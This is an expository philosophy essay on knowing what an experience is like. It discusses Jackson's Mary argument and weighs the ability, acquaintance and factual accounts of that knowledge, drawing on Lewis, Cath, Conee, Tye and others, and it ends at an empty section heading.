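# Knowing what an experience is like without currently having it

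## Mary's new knowledge, and what becomes of it when she looks away

Knowing what an experience is like is knowing how it feels or appears to the person who has it, such as how coffee tastes or how a ripe tomato looks. Philosophers call this feel or appearance the phenomenal character of the experience. People credit one another with this knowledge long after the experience is over. A woman who broke her arm at nine still knows at forty what a broken arm feels like, even when nothing hurts. Philosophers disagree about what she has kept. Some think it is a skill, some think it is a leftover of her direct contact with the pain, and others think it is knowledge of a fact about the pain, which she remembers much as she remembers her postcode.

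Most of the writing on this question grew out of a dispute about physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. In his 1982 knowledge argument, the philosopher Frank Jackson claimed that physicalism is false because a scientist who knew every physical fact about colour vision would still learn something on first seeing red. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, Jackson changed his mind in the late 1990s and now defends physicalism. Other philosophers still defend the argument, and those who reject it often disagree about where it goes wrong.

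### The argument and its two conclusions

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) imagines Mary, a scientist who has to investigate the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television monitor. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and learns everything physical about what happens when people look at ripe tomatoes or the sky and use the words "red" and "blue". She knows which wavelengths stimulate the retina and how the nervous system then produces the throat movements needed to say "The sky is blue". Then she leaves the room, or somebody gives her a colour television. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something about the world and about people's visual experience of it. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that not all information is physical.

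Frank Jackson paired Mary with Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups where everyone else sees one colour. If someone shuffles the tomatoes while Fred is blindfolded, he sorts them the same way once the blindfold comes off. To him the two colours differ as much as yellow differs from blue. Physiologists could find out everything about his eyes and brain and still not know what his extra colour looks like. If surgeons then gave other people an optical system like his, those people would say that they finally knew what it looks like.

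Four years later Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, set the argument out in steps, which come to this:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows everything physical that there is to know about other people.
2. Before she leaves the room, she does not know everything there is to know about other people, because on leaving she learns something about them.
3. So there are truths about other people, and about Mary too, that the physicalist's account leaves out.

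"Physical" here has a broad meaning that includes completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and all the causal facts that follow from them. Physicalists hold that the world is entirely physical, so on their view a person with complete physical knowledge knows everything.

The premises need to mention other people because, before Mary saw anything red, there were no facts about her own experiences of red for her to know, and a physicalist can grant that she learns such facts once she has the experiences. The problem for physicalism is her discovery that other people's experiences had a feature all along that she knew nothing about. Jackson also denied that her ignorance is a failure of imagination or of logic. He claimed that she would not know what seeing red is like, regardless of what she could imagine, and that drawing further consequences from her textbooks would not give her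 that knowledge.

Mary learns two things at once, which the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin separates using a second character, Marianna. Marianna moves from a black-and-white home to one full of arbitrarily coloured things, with abstract paintings, red chairs and blue tables but no bananas and no pictures of the sky. When she is shown a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, she cannot tell which of them looks to her the way a cloudless sky looks to most people. In one sense she now knows what it is like to see blue, but she doesn't learn until she goes outside that other people have that experience when they look at the sky. Jackson's premises concern the knowledge she gains outside, but that knowledge depends on what she learned from the coloured things indoors. If she could no longer grasp how blue looks, her belief about the sky would be reduced to what she had read.

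How much the argument proves depends on how one reads "learns something". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia: The Knowledge Argument* distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, Mary has complete physical knowledge of the facts about colour vision but lacks some knowledge of those facts, so some knowledge of them is not physical knowledge. In the strong version, she knows all the physical facts about colour vision but not all the facts about it, so some facts are not physical. Jackson wanted the strong conclusion, which is the only one of the two that contradicts physicalism.

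Someone can accept the weak conclusion and reject the strong one, because people sometimes gain knowledge without learning a new fact. Suppose John is in Amsterdam and knows that John is in Amsterdam, but has forgotten that he is John and thinks he is in Venice. When he finds out where he is, he learns something he would express as "I am in Amsterdam". Many philosophers would say that he has come to know an old fact in a new way. Most physicalists who answer Jackson say something similar about Mary. They think she already knew the relevant fact about experiences of red in scientific terms, and now also knows it through a phenomenal concept, which represents the experience in terms of how it feels.

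Defenders of the argument think such comparisons make the physicalist's position look stronger than it is. Lois Lane knows that Superman can fly and later learns that Clark Kent can, which is apparently the same fact under another name. Howell (2011) points out in *The Knowledge Argument and the Implications of Phenomenal Knowledge* that she also learns other facts along the way, such as that Clark carries spandex in his briefcase. The defenders hold that people can learn an old fact under a new guise only if they were ignorant of some other fact or had reasoned badly. Mary knows every physical fact and reasons perfectly, so physicalists who say she learns an old fact under a new guise have to show that knowledge of experience is an exception to this principle.

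### How widely people share the judgement about Mary

All of this assumes that Mary in her room does not know what seeing red is like. A few philosophers deny this. The best known, Daniel Dennett, held that people underestimate what complete physical knowledge would let her do. If someone handed her a blue banana as a trick, he argued, she would notice that it was the wrong colour.

*Who knows what Mary knew?* (Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner, 2022), however, reports that 82.1 per cent of participants from the general US population, given a version of the story, answered that Mary does not know what it is like to see red before she sees it. The share was significantly above chance, and the same judgement appeared across demographic groups. This is decent evidence that the judgement does not come from training in philosophy. It does not settle whether the judgement is true, since no respondent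 has ever had complete physical knowledge or met anyone who did.

The result also leaves open what sort of knowledge Mary is missing, as is clear from Stoljar's two-premise version of the argument in *The Knowledge Argument and Two Interpretations of ‘Knowing what it’s like’*. His first premise is that a person could know all the physical facts without knowing what it is like to see something red. His second is that if so, materialism (here another name for physicalism) is false. The survey bears only on the first premise. Respondents would say that Mary lacks the knowledge whether they think of it as a skill or as a fact.

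### Mary shuts her eyes

Suppose Mary has left the room and looked hard at a tomato. Now she shuts her eyes and thinks about lunch. She is not seeing, picturing, or thinking about red. Does she still know what it is like to see red?

Most people would say that Mary still knows what seeing red is like after she looks away, and Jackson's own cases suggest the same. The people with Fred's eyes know more about Fred after the operation, and nothing in the story takes that knowledge away when they stop looking at tomatoes. Michael Tye, a philosopher who has defended several accounts of Mary, also allowed that a person can know what an experience of red is like without having one at the time. If so, something in Mary must make it true that she knows this while she thinks about lunch, and it can't be the experience, because that has stopped. We need a few distinctions to say what it might be.

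Factual knowledge is knowing that something is the case, such as that the last bus leaves at eleven. Know-how is knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle. Acquaintance is direct awareness of a thing or quality, rather than knowledge of truths about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of getting to know a city by visiting it. Textbooks often present these as three kinds of knowledge, none of them a form of another. *Knowing What It Is Like* (Cath 2024) traces this picture to Gilbert Ryle's work on know-how and Bertrand Russell's on acquaintance. Philosophers have challenged it in several ways. Some argue that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way to do it, which would make know-how a form of factual knowledge.

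Another distinction is between occurrent states and dispositional knowledge. An occurrent state is one that is going on now, like a headache. Dispositional, or standing, knowledge is knowledge a person keeps while not using it and can draw on when needed. Factual knowledge can be dispositional, since a man knows his telephone number while he is asleep. So can know-how, since a cyclist still knows how to ride when she is off her bicycle. Acquaintance is harder to classify. If it consists in being aware of something, it seems it should end when the awareness does, although people say they know Lisbon when they are in Leeds.

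Having an experience is also different from knowing what it is like. A man can eat a plate of curry during a quarrel, tasting it throughout, and be unable to say afterwards what it was like. Tye imagines a Mary so distracted that she pays no attention to the first red thing she sees. In his view, she has had the experience but does not yet know what it is like. Conversely, the woman with the mended arm knows what the pain is like without feeling it. The distinction is especially important for acquaintance, because philosophers sometimes use the word for a kind of knowledge and sometimes for the experience itself. If it means only the experience, then "Mary gains acquaintance with red" just means that she sees red for the first time, which nobody disputes.

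Three answers to the question about lunch are available:

- On the ability hypothesis, which David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow proposed, Mary still knows what red is like because she keeps abilities such as imagining, remembering and recognising the experience.
- On the acquaintance hypothesis, knowing what red is like is being directly aware of the experience, so that once her eyes are shut and her mind is elsewhere Mary has at most some remnant of that knowledge or a means of getting it back.
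- On the factual view, which some authors call intellectualism, Mary knows a true answer to the question what seeing red is like, and she goes on knowing it as she goes on knowing other facts.

The ability hypothesis fits Mary's knowledge rather well after she looks away from the tomato, because abilities are standing states that can outlast an experience, which is an event. The acquaintance hypothesis better fits her knowledge while she is still looking. Cath describes a compromise on which her knowledge consists in acquaintance while the experience lasts and in abilities afterwards. He limits it to one sense of "knowing what it is like", in which a person knows the experience itself rather than the answer to a question. He also expects defenders of the ability hypothesis to reject the compromise for mistaking a feature of experiences, that they are events, for a feature of our knowledge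 of them.

### Why a physicalist might want an ability

The ability hypothesis lets physicalists agree with the 82 per cent and remain physicalists. Someone who has read everything ever written about bicycles gains something substantial by learning to ride one, but this does not show that the books left out a truth about bicycles. If Mary's gain is of this sort, she can leave the room with a new ability and no new fact. On this view, her earlier knowledge of other people's experiences was complete, but she could not imagine or recognise such experiences herself. The second premise of Jackson's numbered version therefore fails. The reply even blocks the weak conclusion, which assumes that Mary's new knowledge is knowledge of facts.

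The acquaintance hypothesis would serve the same purpose, since it also holds that Mary learns no new fact. But the ability hypothesis has an added attraction for physicalists. Brains and bodies give people many abilities that nobody considers a threat to physicalism, while direct awareness of how an experience feels is close to what a physicalist has to explain.

None of this is a reason to believe the ability hypothesis. Cath thinks it odd, and perhaps bad method, to let the fate of physicalism guide an account of a certain kind of knowledge, and he is surely right that the account has to fit the woman with the broken arm as well as Mary. The reply to Jackson also needs more than the plausible claim that abilities are what Mary keeps when she shuts her eyes. If she learned a new fact while looking at the tomato, or keeps one alongside her abilities, his second premise stands. Jackson accepted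 that Mary would leave the room able to imagine and remember red, but asked whether it was plausible that this was all she had acquired.

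## Knowing as an ability to imagine, remember and recognise

Laurence Nemirow was the first to propose this idea, in a 1980 review of a book by Thomas Nagel, before Jackson published the story of Mary. Nagel had argued that we could know all the objective facts about a bat's sonar without knowing what it is like to perceive with it. Nemirow suggested that understanding an experience is being able to put oneself, at will, into a state that represents it, so a person understands seeing red if she can visualise red when she wants to. David Lewis defended the suggestion in a talk in Melbourne in July 1981 and became its best-known advocate.

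Nemirow and Lewis named different abilities, and Lewis later changed his list. Nemirow named only one. In a 1990 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identified knowing what an experience is like with "knowing how to imagine having the experience". In a postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) listed the abilities to recognise the experience, to imagine it, and to predict one's own behaviour by imaginative experiments. For example, someone who knows the taste of Vegemite, a salty Australian yeast spread, can easily predict whether she would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. In *What Experience Teaches*, Lewis (1988) listed remembering, imagining and recognising, and treated prediction as one of the uses of imagination.

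Most philosophers use "the ability hypothesis" to mean the later trio of abilities to imagine, remember and recognise an experience, but a few have proposed other abilities. Bence Nanay suggests that Mary learns to tell one type of awareness from another. *Neo-Lewisian perspectives on consciousness and information* argues that she becomes able to direct her attention in new ways and, unlike Lewis, accepts that she also gains information.

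### Why Lewis rejected phenomenal information

Lewis thought Mary gains either phenomenal information or the abilities to imagine, remember and recognise an experience. He rejected the first account because he found it strange and incompatible with physicalism, and because he thought the second explained everything the first did.

The argument depends on a technical use of "information". As Schwarz explains in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, Lewis most probably means the exclusion of possible worlds, which are complete ways the world might have been. A traveller who learns that the last bus leaves at eleven excludes every possibility in which it leaves at any other time. Supposed news that excludes no possibilities is not information in this sense.

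Lewis called the rival account the Hypothesis of Phenomenal Information. On this account, Mary's lessons had narrowed the physical possibilities to one but left open how red looks, and she learns this when she sees the tomato. Lewis compared her to someone trying to locate a point on a plane. Measurements along the x-axis can fix the x-coordinate exactly but leave every value of y open, so finding y requires another kind of measurement.

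If that is what happens to Mary, physicalism is false. Seeing the tomato can rule out a possibility only if there are at least two possibilities that are alike in every physical respect but differ in how red looks. Lewis's physicalism forbids this. According to Stoljar's *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, materialism is true of our world if any possible world that duplicates it physically, and has no basic properties foreign to it, duplicates it in every respect. The condition about foreign properties allows a physicalist to accept that there might have been a world just like ours with ectoplasm added, while denying that our world contains any. Lewis wrote in the postscript that to grant a sort of information that physicalists overlook "would be defeat".

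This gives only physicalists a reason to reject phenomenal information, and in the 1980s Jackson was willing to reject physicalism instead. Lewis therefore looked for a problem that dualists would face too. He imagined that non-physical things happen in people's minds and that a science, which he called parapsychology, studies them. Mary masters this science through lessons on her black-and-white screen, but she still has no idea what red looks like. So the original intuition about her was that lessons in any subject, not just physics, would leave her ignorant of this. If phenomenal information exists, no course could include it, and Lewis thought this made it much stranger than information about spirits.

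A dualist can accept Lewis's point. When Paul Churchland raised a similar objection, Jackson replied in 1986 that it is plausible that lectures could give Mary the whole physical story, but a dualist has no reason to think they could give her the whole dualist one. Still, Lewis's point has some force. If the problem lies with lessons as such, it makes sense to look for an explanation in what lessons can and cannot do, and lessons are well known to be a poor way of passing on some abilities, such as whistling.

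Lewis illustrated his alternative with an imaginary machine that has two parts. One is a data bank, which stores what people tell it and reasons from that information. The other recognises patterns. When someone shows it a pattern, it makes a template and uses it to recognise that pattern later. The two parts share a case, but the machine cannot make templates from descriptions. If someone gave it a full description of a pattern it had never been shown, it would have all the information about the pattern but still be unable to recognise it. Showing it the pattern would give it a new ability but no new information. Lewis thought that people might be rather like this machine.

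If knowing what an experience is like consists of abilities to imagine, remember and recognise it, then everything that phenomenal information was supposed to explain has an ordinary explanation. Mary gains these abilities when she sees red. Her lessons could not give them to her, because they gave her information, and a person can have any amount of information and still lack the abilities. Experience does provide them, but Lewis thought this was only a fact about how people normally work. A surgeon or a magician who left the right traces in Mary's brain would give her the same knowledge without showing her anything red.

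The weak point is the claim that there are only two accounts to choose from. Most physicalists think that Mary comes to know an old fact through a new concept, which is neither an ability nor information in Lewis's sense. According to Schwarz, Lewis found it plausible that Mary acquires new concepts but denied that this could explain her progress. A person who learns Russian also acquires new means of representing things, and nobody concludes that there are special facts which only Russian speakers can know. But the comparison assumes that Mary's new concept could in principle be translated into the scientific ones she already had, as Russian can be translated into English, and physicalists who believe in phenomenal concepts deny that. Lewis's reply was that anyone who knew all the physical facts could in principle deduce the rest, which, as Stoljar explains, he held because of a general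 theory about necessary truths. He gives people who don't accept that theory little reason to give up phenomenal concepts.

Lewis claimed less than his critics often suppose. He accepted that Mary learns various truths when she leaves the room, such as that she is now seeing colours, which she couldn't have known earlier because it wasn't true. He denied that knowing what red is like consists in knowing truths of this sort, or that any of them rules out a way the world might have been. In a later paper, which Schwarz quotes, he remarked that new abilities, new relations of acquaintance and new means of representation "need not be taken as rival alternatives". So the fact that Mary learns some truths along with her abilities is no objection to Lewis. A critic has to show that someone can have the abilities without the knowledge, or the knowledge without the abilities, or that Mary rules out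 some possibility about the world that her knowledge of physics didn't.

### Abilities at rest

Lewis was mainly concerned with the moment when Mary first sees red, but his hypothesis applies at least as well to the rest of her life, because she keeps her abilities while she is not using them. Even with her eyes shut and while thinking about something else, she would succeed if she tried to imagine red, and she would recognise it if she opened her eyes and saw it. Seeing the tomato made some lasting change in her that gives her both abilities.

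The ability hypothesis also explains how people lose this knowledge. A man who ate durian once in his twenties may find at fifty that he can barely recall the taste. He might say that he hardly knows what it is like any more, and on Lewis's view that would be literally true, because he has nearly lost an ability. This gives the hypothesis an advantage over the acquaintance hypothesis but not over the factual view, because people gradually forget facts too.

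### Cath's retention hypothesis

In *Knowing what it is like and the three “Rs”*, Yuri Cath (2024) adopts this part of Lewis's view without requiring the rest. To show how long such knowledge can last, he writes that he has not seen his mother's face for much too long but still knows what it is like to see it, which is why he will be happy and not surprised when he sees her again in New Zealand. His retention hypothesis is that people keep this knowledge by keeping Lewis's abilities to imagine, remember and recognise the experience.

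Lewis's own view was much stronger. In his book on the subject, Cath divides it into two claims. The first is that knowing what an experience is like is knowing how to imagine, remember and recognise it. The second is that this know-how consists in abilities that involve no factual knowledge. Together they imply that knowing what an experience is like involves no factual knowledge. The view has few defenders today, partly because some philosophers take know-how to be factual knowledge. The retention hypothesis concerns only how the knowledge lasts, so people who disagree about what the knowledge is can still accept it.

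The ability hypothesis implies the retention hypothesis, because on that view keeping the knowledge just is keeping the abilities. Earl Conee, who proposed the acquaintance hypothesis, can also accept the retention hypothesis, because his view allows the knowledge to depend on the abilities once the experience has ended.

A person could imagine, remember and recognise the taste of Vegemite without answering the question of what it is like, so a defender of the factual view needs more than these abilities. Cath adds that the person must be disposed to judge correctly, when imagining the taste or encountering it again, that this is how it feels to eat Vegemite. The person still needs the abilities, because without them they would have no taste in mind for "this" to refer to.

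Suppose that everyone who still knows the taste of Vegemite can also imagine or recognise it. The knowledge might simply be that ability, or people might have a stored belief about the taste which, when held in the right way, enables them to imagine it. Both views fit the observation, so it cannot decide between them.

### Vegemite a year later

Cath describes Eric, an American who tastes Vegemite for the first time. Suppose he did so on a visit to Melbourne a year ago and has not tasted it since. On the retention hypothesis, whether he still knows what it is like depends on whether he can imagine, remember and recognise the taste. Each of these verbs has a sense in which he could have done it, or something very like it, before the visit.

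Before his trip, Eric could already imagine eating Vegemite, but he imagined it wrongly, because his Australian friends had deliberately misled him into expecting something sweet with a taste of liquorice. Since people can imagine a thing wrongly without having experienced it, the ability has to be an ability to imagine the taste accurately. Eric must also be able to bring the taste itself back to mind. Imagining *that* Vegemite is salty and a little like soy sauce is not enough, because he could have done that from an honest friend's description.

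Cath explains this as a kind of simulation. When Eric imagines the taste, his imagining has some of the phenomenal properties that the tasting had, and it represents the tasting partly because it has them. Its accuracy depends partly on how many it shares. It won't share them all, which is why imagining a foul medicine is not as bad as swallowing it. So Eric still has the ability a year later if he can call up something of that salty taste. Cath doesn't say how much of it he must call up, and this seems hard to specify.

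To remember the taste, Eric has to imagine it in this way, and his imagining has to be connected with his own past. He might recall the dark paste on the knife and the slice of toast but not the taste, in which case he would remember the breakfast but not, in the relevant sense, what Vegemite is like. Or he might have forgotten the breakfast and still be able to bring back the taste, as someone can hear a Chopin prelude in her head without recalling any occasion when she heard it. Cath thinks the second kind of memory is what counts, and follows the philosopher Barbara Montero in calling it qualitative memory. It requires at least that Eric imagine the taste and that he has tasted Vegemite before. Cath leaves open what else is needed. Some philosophers would add that the past tasting must cause the present imagining in the right way, while others appeal to a feeling of pastness, or to Eric's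 intention to recall something and not merely to imagine it.

To recognise the taste of Vegemite, Eric has to be tasting it, and it has to strike him as a taste he has met before, whether or not he can name it. Naming it correctly isn't enough. If a friend slipped Vegemite into his sandwich, Eric might think "Vegemite!" at the first bite, but a well-read novice might manage that too by comparing the taste with descriptions of it. Cath gives the example of labyrinthitis, an inflammation of the inner ear that he had about ten years ago and that made the room seem to spin. Someone who knew the symptoms from a textbook could work out that they had it, but Cath is confident that if it came back he would also find the feeling itself familiar. Recognition can also come before the name, as when a dinner guest knows the smell coming from the kitchen but needs a moment to place it as nutmeg.

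### Why imagining comes first

Eric may well have one of these abilities without the others, and Cath does not think they matter equally. He ranks imagining above remembering because, on his analysis, remembering a taste means imagining it and meeting some further condition, so nobody could lose the ability to imagine a taste and still remember it. As Cath notes, Lewis saw that a person might lose the ability to remember eating Vegemite but keep the ability to imagine it, and he seems to have assumed that such a person would still know what eating it is like. Lewis was also prepared to credit this knowledge to someone who got her abilities from a magician and so had no past experience to remember.

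Recognition does not depend on imagining in the same way. Many people cannot imagine the theme tune of a television programme they watched as children but would recognise it at once if they heard it. But someone who can only recognise an experience cannot use her knowledge of it until she has the experience again. If Eric can imagine the taste of Vegemite, he can do so whenever he likes, for example to decide whether to buy a jar. Cath gives the example of a head chef who needs a cook to run her kitchen while she is on holiday. The cook must be able to recognise too much salt when he tastes it, but also to imagine what more umami would do to a dish before he adds any. When people are not having an experience, they use their knowledge of what it is like mainly by imagining it.

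Nemirow's version of the ability hypothesis requires a person to be able to imagine an experience in order to know what it is like, but Cath does not. Montero takes a stricter view than Cath about pain. She thinks people can recognise pain but cannot call it back to mind, and so do not know what it is like when they are not in pain. Cath responds with the example of a sighted person with aphantasia, who cannot form good visual images of the faces of people she knows but recognises them when she sees them. It would be odd to say that she stops knowing what it is like to see her mother whenever her mother leaves the room. In Cath's view, the three abilities are central to a cluster of features that we associate with knowing what an experience is like. Which of them a person must have, and how many, depends on the interests of whoever is asking. A chef might deny that a cook who can only recognise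 a flavour knows what it is like, while a friend who wants to know whether the cook has ever tasted it would accept that he does.

This is a believable account of how people talk, but it is awkward for Lewis, who said that having the knowledge just is having the abilities. If one person can have the knowledge by being able to imagine the experience and another by being able to recognise it, the knowledge is not the same thing as having all three abilities. He could say instead that it consists in having enough of them, but he would then have to explain why such different abilities count as knowing the same thing. One obvious explanation is that both people know how the experience feels, and this enables one to imagine it and the other to recognise it.

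## Knowing as direct awareness while the experience lasts

While Mary is looking at the tomato, she seems to know what red looks like because she can see it. She doesn't have to picture or recall red, and it makes no obvious difference whether she could. In a 1994 paper, Earl Conee developed this idea into the acquaintance hypothesis, according to which a person knows what an experience is like by having it and noticing it.

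According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Conee held that to know something by acquaintance is to be familiar with it in the most direct way possible to be aware of it. For a quality such as the look of red, that means experiencing it. Mary has only read about red, so she becomes acquainted with it when she leaves the room and sees it. Neither the facts nor the skills she had before could have given her this acquaintance.

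Conee used the theory to defend physicalism. He supposed that the look of red is a physical property of experiences and that Mary knew all the facts about it in her room. She could even have pointed at someone attending to a tomato and thought that red things look *that* way to people. When she sees a tomato herself, she becomes directly aware of a property she already knew all the facts about. Cath doubts that Mary's earlier thought was the same piece of knowledge as the one she has when she points to her own experience. Brie Gertler worried instead that dualists can explain why having an experience is the most direct way to get to know its quality, while physicalists cannot.

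Because the theory requires a person to notice the experience, Conee can say that the man who ate his curry during a quarrel never knew what the taste was like. He tasted the curry but paid the taste no attention. Gertler, in *Renewed Acquaintance*, asks readers to pinch themselves gently and attend to how it feels. She writes that philosophers generally agree that a person can learn something about her current experience in this way, though they disagree about what sort of knowledge it is.

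### A Mary who cannot picture anything

Conee's main argument against Lewis used a new version of the story, in which Mary cannot visualise anything. She leaves the room and stares at a tomato. Conee thought it evident that at that moment she knows what it is like to see red. But she cannot imagine seeing red, so she lacks Lewis's full set of abilities. Conee concluded that the knowledge requires "no ability to do anything other than to notice an experience".

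Nemirow replied that by taking away Mary's imagination, Conee might also have taken away her knowledge. When we say that ordinary people staring at a tomato know what it is like to see one, we assume they have a "panoply of imaginative abilities". This Mary has none of them, so the same judgement may not be reliable for her.

Cath does not think this meets the objection. Conee agreed that the knowledge and the abilities normally go together, but claimed that one could exist without the other. If so, they are not the same thing. Cath is right, but the case proves less than Conee thought. A Mary who cannot visualise anything may still recognise red the next time she sees it, just as people with aphantasia recognise faces they cannot picture. Her case therefore counts against Nemirow, who identified the knowledge with the ability to imagine, and against Lewis if he required all three abilities,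 but not against someone who thinks that being able to recognise red is enough.

To remove that ability too, Conee would have to add that Mary forgets how red looks the instant she turns away. It is then much less obvious whether she ever knew what red looked like. Some people will say that she knew while she was looking, and others that she saw the color without ever taking it in. Nemirow would presumably agree with the second group, and nothing in Conee's story gives him a reason to change his mind.

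### An exact shade of red

Michael Tye gave a more persuasive case, because the person in it can have a normal memory and imagination. In his book *Consciousness, Color, and Content* (2000), Mary looks at a rose of a specific shade, which he calls red17. While she attends to the rose, she knows what it is like to see that shade. But people's memory for colour is coarse. David Papineau notes that most observers can reliably match only a few dozen colours when they see the samples one after another. Once Mary has turned away, she cannot imagine red17 exactly, remember it as that shade or distinguish it from similar shades when she sees it again. Tye concluded that while she was looking at the rose, she had the knowledge without these abilities.

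In a comment on *The Knowledge Argument and the Ability Hypothesis* (2010), a post on a university course blog, a student makes a good objection. Tye needs Mary to lack the abilities while she has the knowledge, but he has shown only that she lacks them later. Perhaps she has both while she looks at the rose and loses both when she turns away. Some abilities do last only a few seconds, such as the ability to repeat a long number one has just read.

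But that person would succeed if she tried at once. The student would have a point if Mary could hold red17 in mind for a second or two after turning away. But if she would fail however soon she tried, it is hard to see in what sense she could imagine or recognise the shade while she was looking at the rose.

A defender of the ability hypothesis might look instead for an ability that Mary has only during the experience. Tye considered one candidate, the ability to introspect the experience and think of it as "this". He argued that his distracted Mary, who pays no attention to the first red thing she sees, has this ability but doesn't yet know what it is like to see red. She could think "this is what it is like to see red", but she doesn't, because her mind is on something else. If Tye is right, having the ability is not enough, and she has to use it. But once she does, she knows *that* this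 is an experience of red. This is factual knowledge, which Lewis and Nemirow had wanted to avoid.

Conee's view fits both of Tye's cases. On this view, Mary knows red17 because she sees and notices it, and the distracted Mary does not know red because she has not noticed it.

### Once the tomato is out of sight

If Mary's knowledge consists in having the experience and noticing it, she loses that knowledge when she shuts her eyes and thinks about something else. Conee can avoid this result because he allowed that abilities might be involved once the experience has ended. This leads to the compromise Cath describes, which explains the knowledge by acquaintance during the experience and by abilities afterwards.

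Tye's book of 2000 contains a split answer of a slightly different kind, in the form of a definition. A person knows what it is like to undergo an experience if and only if at least one of these is true:

- she now has factual knowledge about the experience, of the sort she would express with the word "this", and got it by introspecting the experience as it goes on; or
- she has Lewis's abilities with respect to the experience.

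The first condition covers Mary while she attends to the rose, and the second covers her while she thinks about something else. Tye needed both because people can't introspect experiences they aren't having, yet they know what many of those experiences are like. He also needed a separate reply to Jackson for each condition. While Mary is looking at the rose, Tye said, she knows an old physical fact in a new way. Later, when she has only the abilities, her knowledge of what the experience is like is not factual knowledge.

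The definition fits Tye's judgement about the distracted Mary only if her first sight of red leaves no useful trace. Suppose instead that she would be able to recognise, imagine and remember red the next day, although she had paid no attention to it. She then meets the second condition straight away, and the definition implies that she knows what seeing red is like even while she is ignoring it.

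### Knowing a colour without knowing anything about it

In *Consciousness Revisited* (2009), Tye gave up phenomenal concepts and appealed to acquaintance to answer Jackson. On his new account, Mary is acquainted with the colour red when she first sees it, and so knows that this is what it is like to experience red. Her knowledge of the colour itself is not knowledge of any truth. Tye thought that a person conscious of a shade of red thereby knows that shade, even if she knows no truths about it and no longer knows it a few moments after turning away. He also thought this knowledge was complete, in that learning truths about the shade could not improve it.

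Tye claimed that knowing a shade in this way is knowledge in a perfectly ordinary sense of the word. Crane (2012), in *Tye on Acquaintance and the Problem of Consciousness*, disagrees, and uses his knowledge of Tye and of Athens as ordinary examples. He knows some truths about each, could know each better, and still knows them when he is asleep. Knowing a shade, as Tye describes it, has none of these features. It also differs from acquaintance as Bertrand Russell understood it. Russell thought it natural to say that he was acquainted with an object even when it was not before his mind, provided it had been and would be again when the occasion arose.

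Crane suspects that there is no such thing as knowing a shade of red in Tye's sense. This knowledge can't be knowing which shade it is or what it is called, since those are truths about the shade. It can't be the ability to recognise the shade either, because Tye says that the knowledge may be gone a moment later. Crane also thinks Tye can do without it. When Mary sees red, her experience puts her in a position to know that this is what seeing red is like. On this account, the only knowledge involved is factual, and it rests on an experience.

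In *What Acquaintance Teaches* (2019), Grzankowski and Tye argue that what it takes to know a thing depends on the thing. Someone could sit in Trafalgar Square for a month and not know London, because there is so much more of London to see. A single shade of red has no further parts, so a person who has seen it has seen all of it. This is a reasonable explanation of why knowing a colour should differ from knowing a city. But it doesn't answer Crane's objection that Tye has given no independent reason to think a person who is conscious of a colour has a special kind of knowledge of it, beyond seeing it and being able to learn truths about it.

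In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) raises a more general challenge, arguing that realists, who think phenomenal character exists, cannot explain how having an experience relates to knowing it. He is an illusionist, which means he thinks phenomenal character only seems to exist.

If people could be wrong about their experiences, a machine could put someone in agony that she was aware of as pleasure, or give her pleasure that she was aware of as agony. Shabasson expects that anyone forced to choose would choose the first, and concludes that the underlying experience would play no part in what it was like for her.

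If people instead cannot be wrong, he argues, then anyone who has an experience must know that she is in a state that is like something for her, which is what he means by an experience. A definition of experience would then have to mention this knowledge, which would make it circular. He compares this to defining a cow as an animal that Prince Charles knows to be a cow, an example from the philosopher J. A. Burgess.

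A believer in acquaintance can best reply that knowing a quality does not involve knowing any truth about it. A baby could be acquainted with pain without knowing that pain is an experience, or even that there is something it is like to have it. The definition would then not need the circular clause. Shabasson says he takes no position on whether the object of the knowledge is a proposition, but this part of his argument requires the subject to know *that* her state is like something. However, the believer's reply makes it harder to explain to Crane why acquaintance counts as knowledge, because it reduces what a person has to know about a quality to be acquainted with it.

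### Marmite and a forgotten sweet

Grzankowski and Tye hold that knowing what an experience is like takes a true answer to the question of what it is like, as well as acquaintance. They imagine a Mary whose contact lenses have let her see only in black and white since birth. She has painted her own room in bright colours, and on her thirtieth birthday the lenses dissolve. If someone had mislabelled the paint cans, she might look at a green wall and think "So this is red!". She would be acquainted with green, but she would not know what it is like to see red, because her answer to that question would be false. She would also not know if she saw red but formed no thought about it.

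Grzankowski and Tye also deny that having a true answer is enough for knowing what an experience is like. In a further version of the case, Mary sees red, thinks how amazing the experience is, and then loses all memory of it and gets new lenses. Later she watches what she takes to be a live video call with a friend who is seeing red for the first time, but the woman on the screen is Mary herself. The woman says, "This experience is amazing," and Mary points at the screen and repeats it. She now has the same true thought about the same experience as before, but she no longer knows what it is like. They explain the difference by her reason for believing it, which was at first her own acquaintance with red and is now that someone told her.

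On their account, a person knows what it is like to see red when she knows a suitable answer to the question "What is it like to see red?" and her reason for that answer is her own acquaintance with red. The account has to cover people who are not seeing red, since, they say, people with normal vision know what red is like even while asleep. They therefore hold that acquaintance can outlast the experience. Shortly before writing the paper, Grzankowski tried Marmite, a British yeast spread, which tasted quite different from the salty, beefy flavour he expected. He says he still knows the taste because he can recall and imagine it and is confident he could identify it. By contrast, someone may remember that she loved a sweet as a child but no longer remember how it tasted. She has lost her acquaintance with the taste because she has lost the abilities that sustained it.

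This account is tidier than the 2000 definition because Mary needs an answer that rests on acquaintance whether her eyes are open or shut. It also gives the abilities Lewis describes a sensible role, which is to keep Grzankowski's beliefs about the taste of Marmite connected to that taste.

Saying that abilities "sustain" acquaintance suggests that acquaintance is something more than the abilities, just as a friendship sustained by letters is something more than the letters. But it is not clear what more there is to Grzankowski's acquaintance with Marmite while he is asleep and not aware of any taste. He and Tye say that someone who has the abilities remains acquainted, but they do not describe anything else that remaining acquainted involves. If there is nothing else, then "acquaintance" means direct awareness during the tasting and, afterwards, a set of abilities that the tasting left behind,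 which is the split answer again, now applied to being acquainted.

### One kind of knowledge or two
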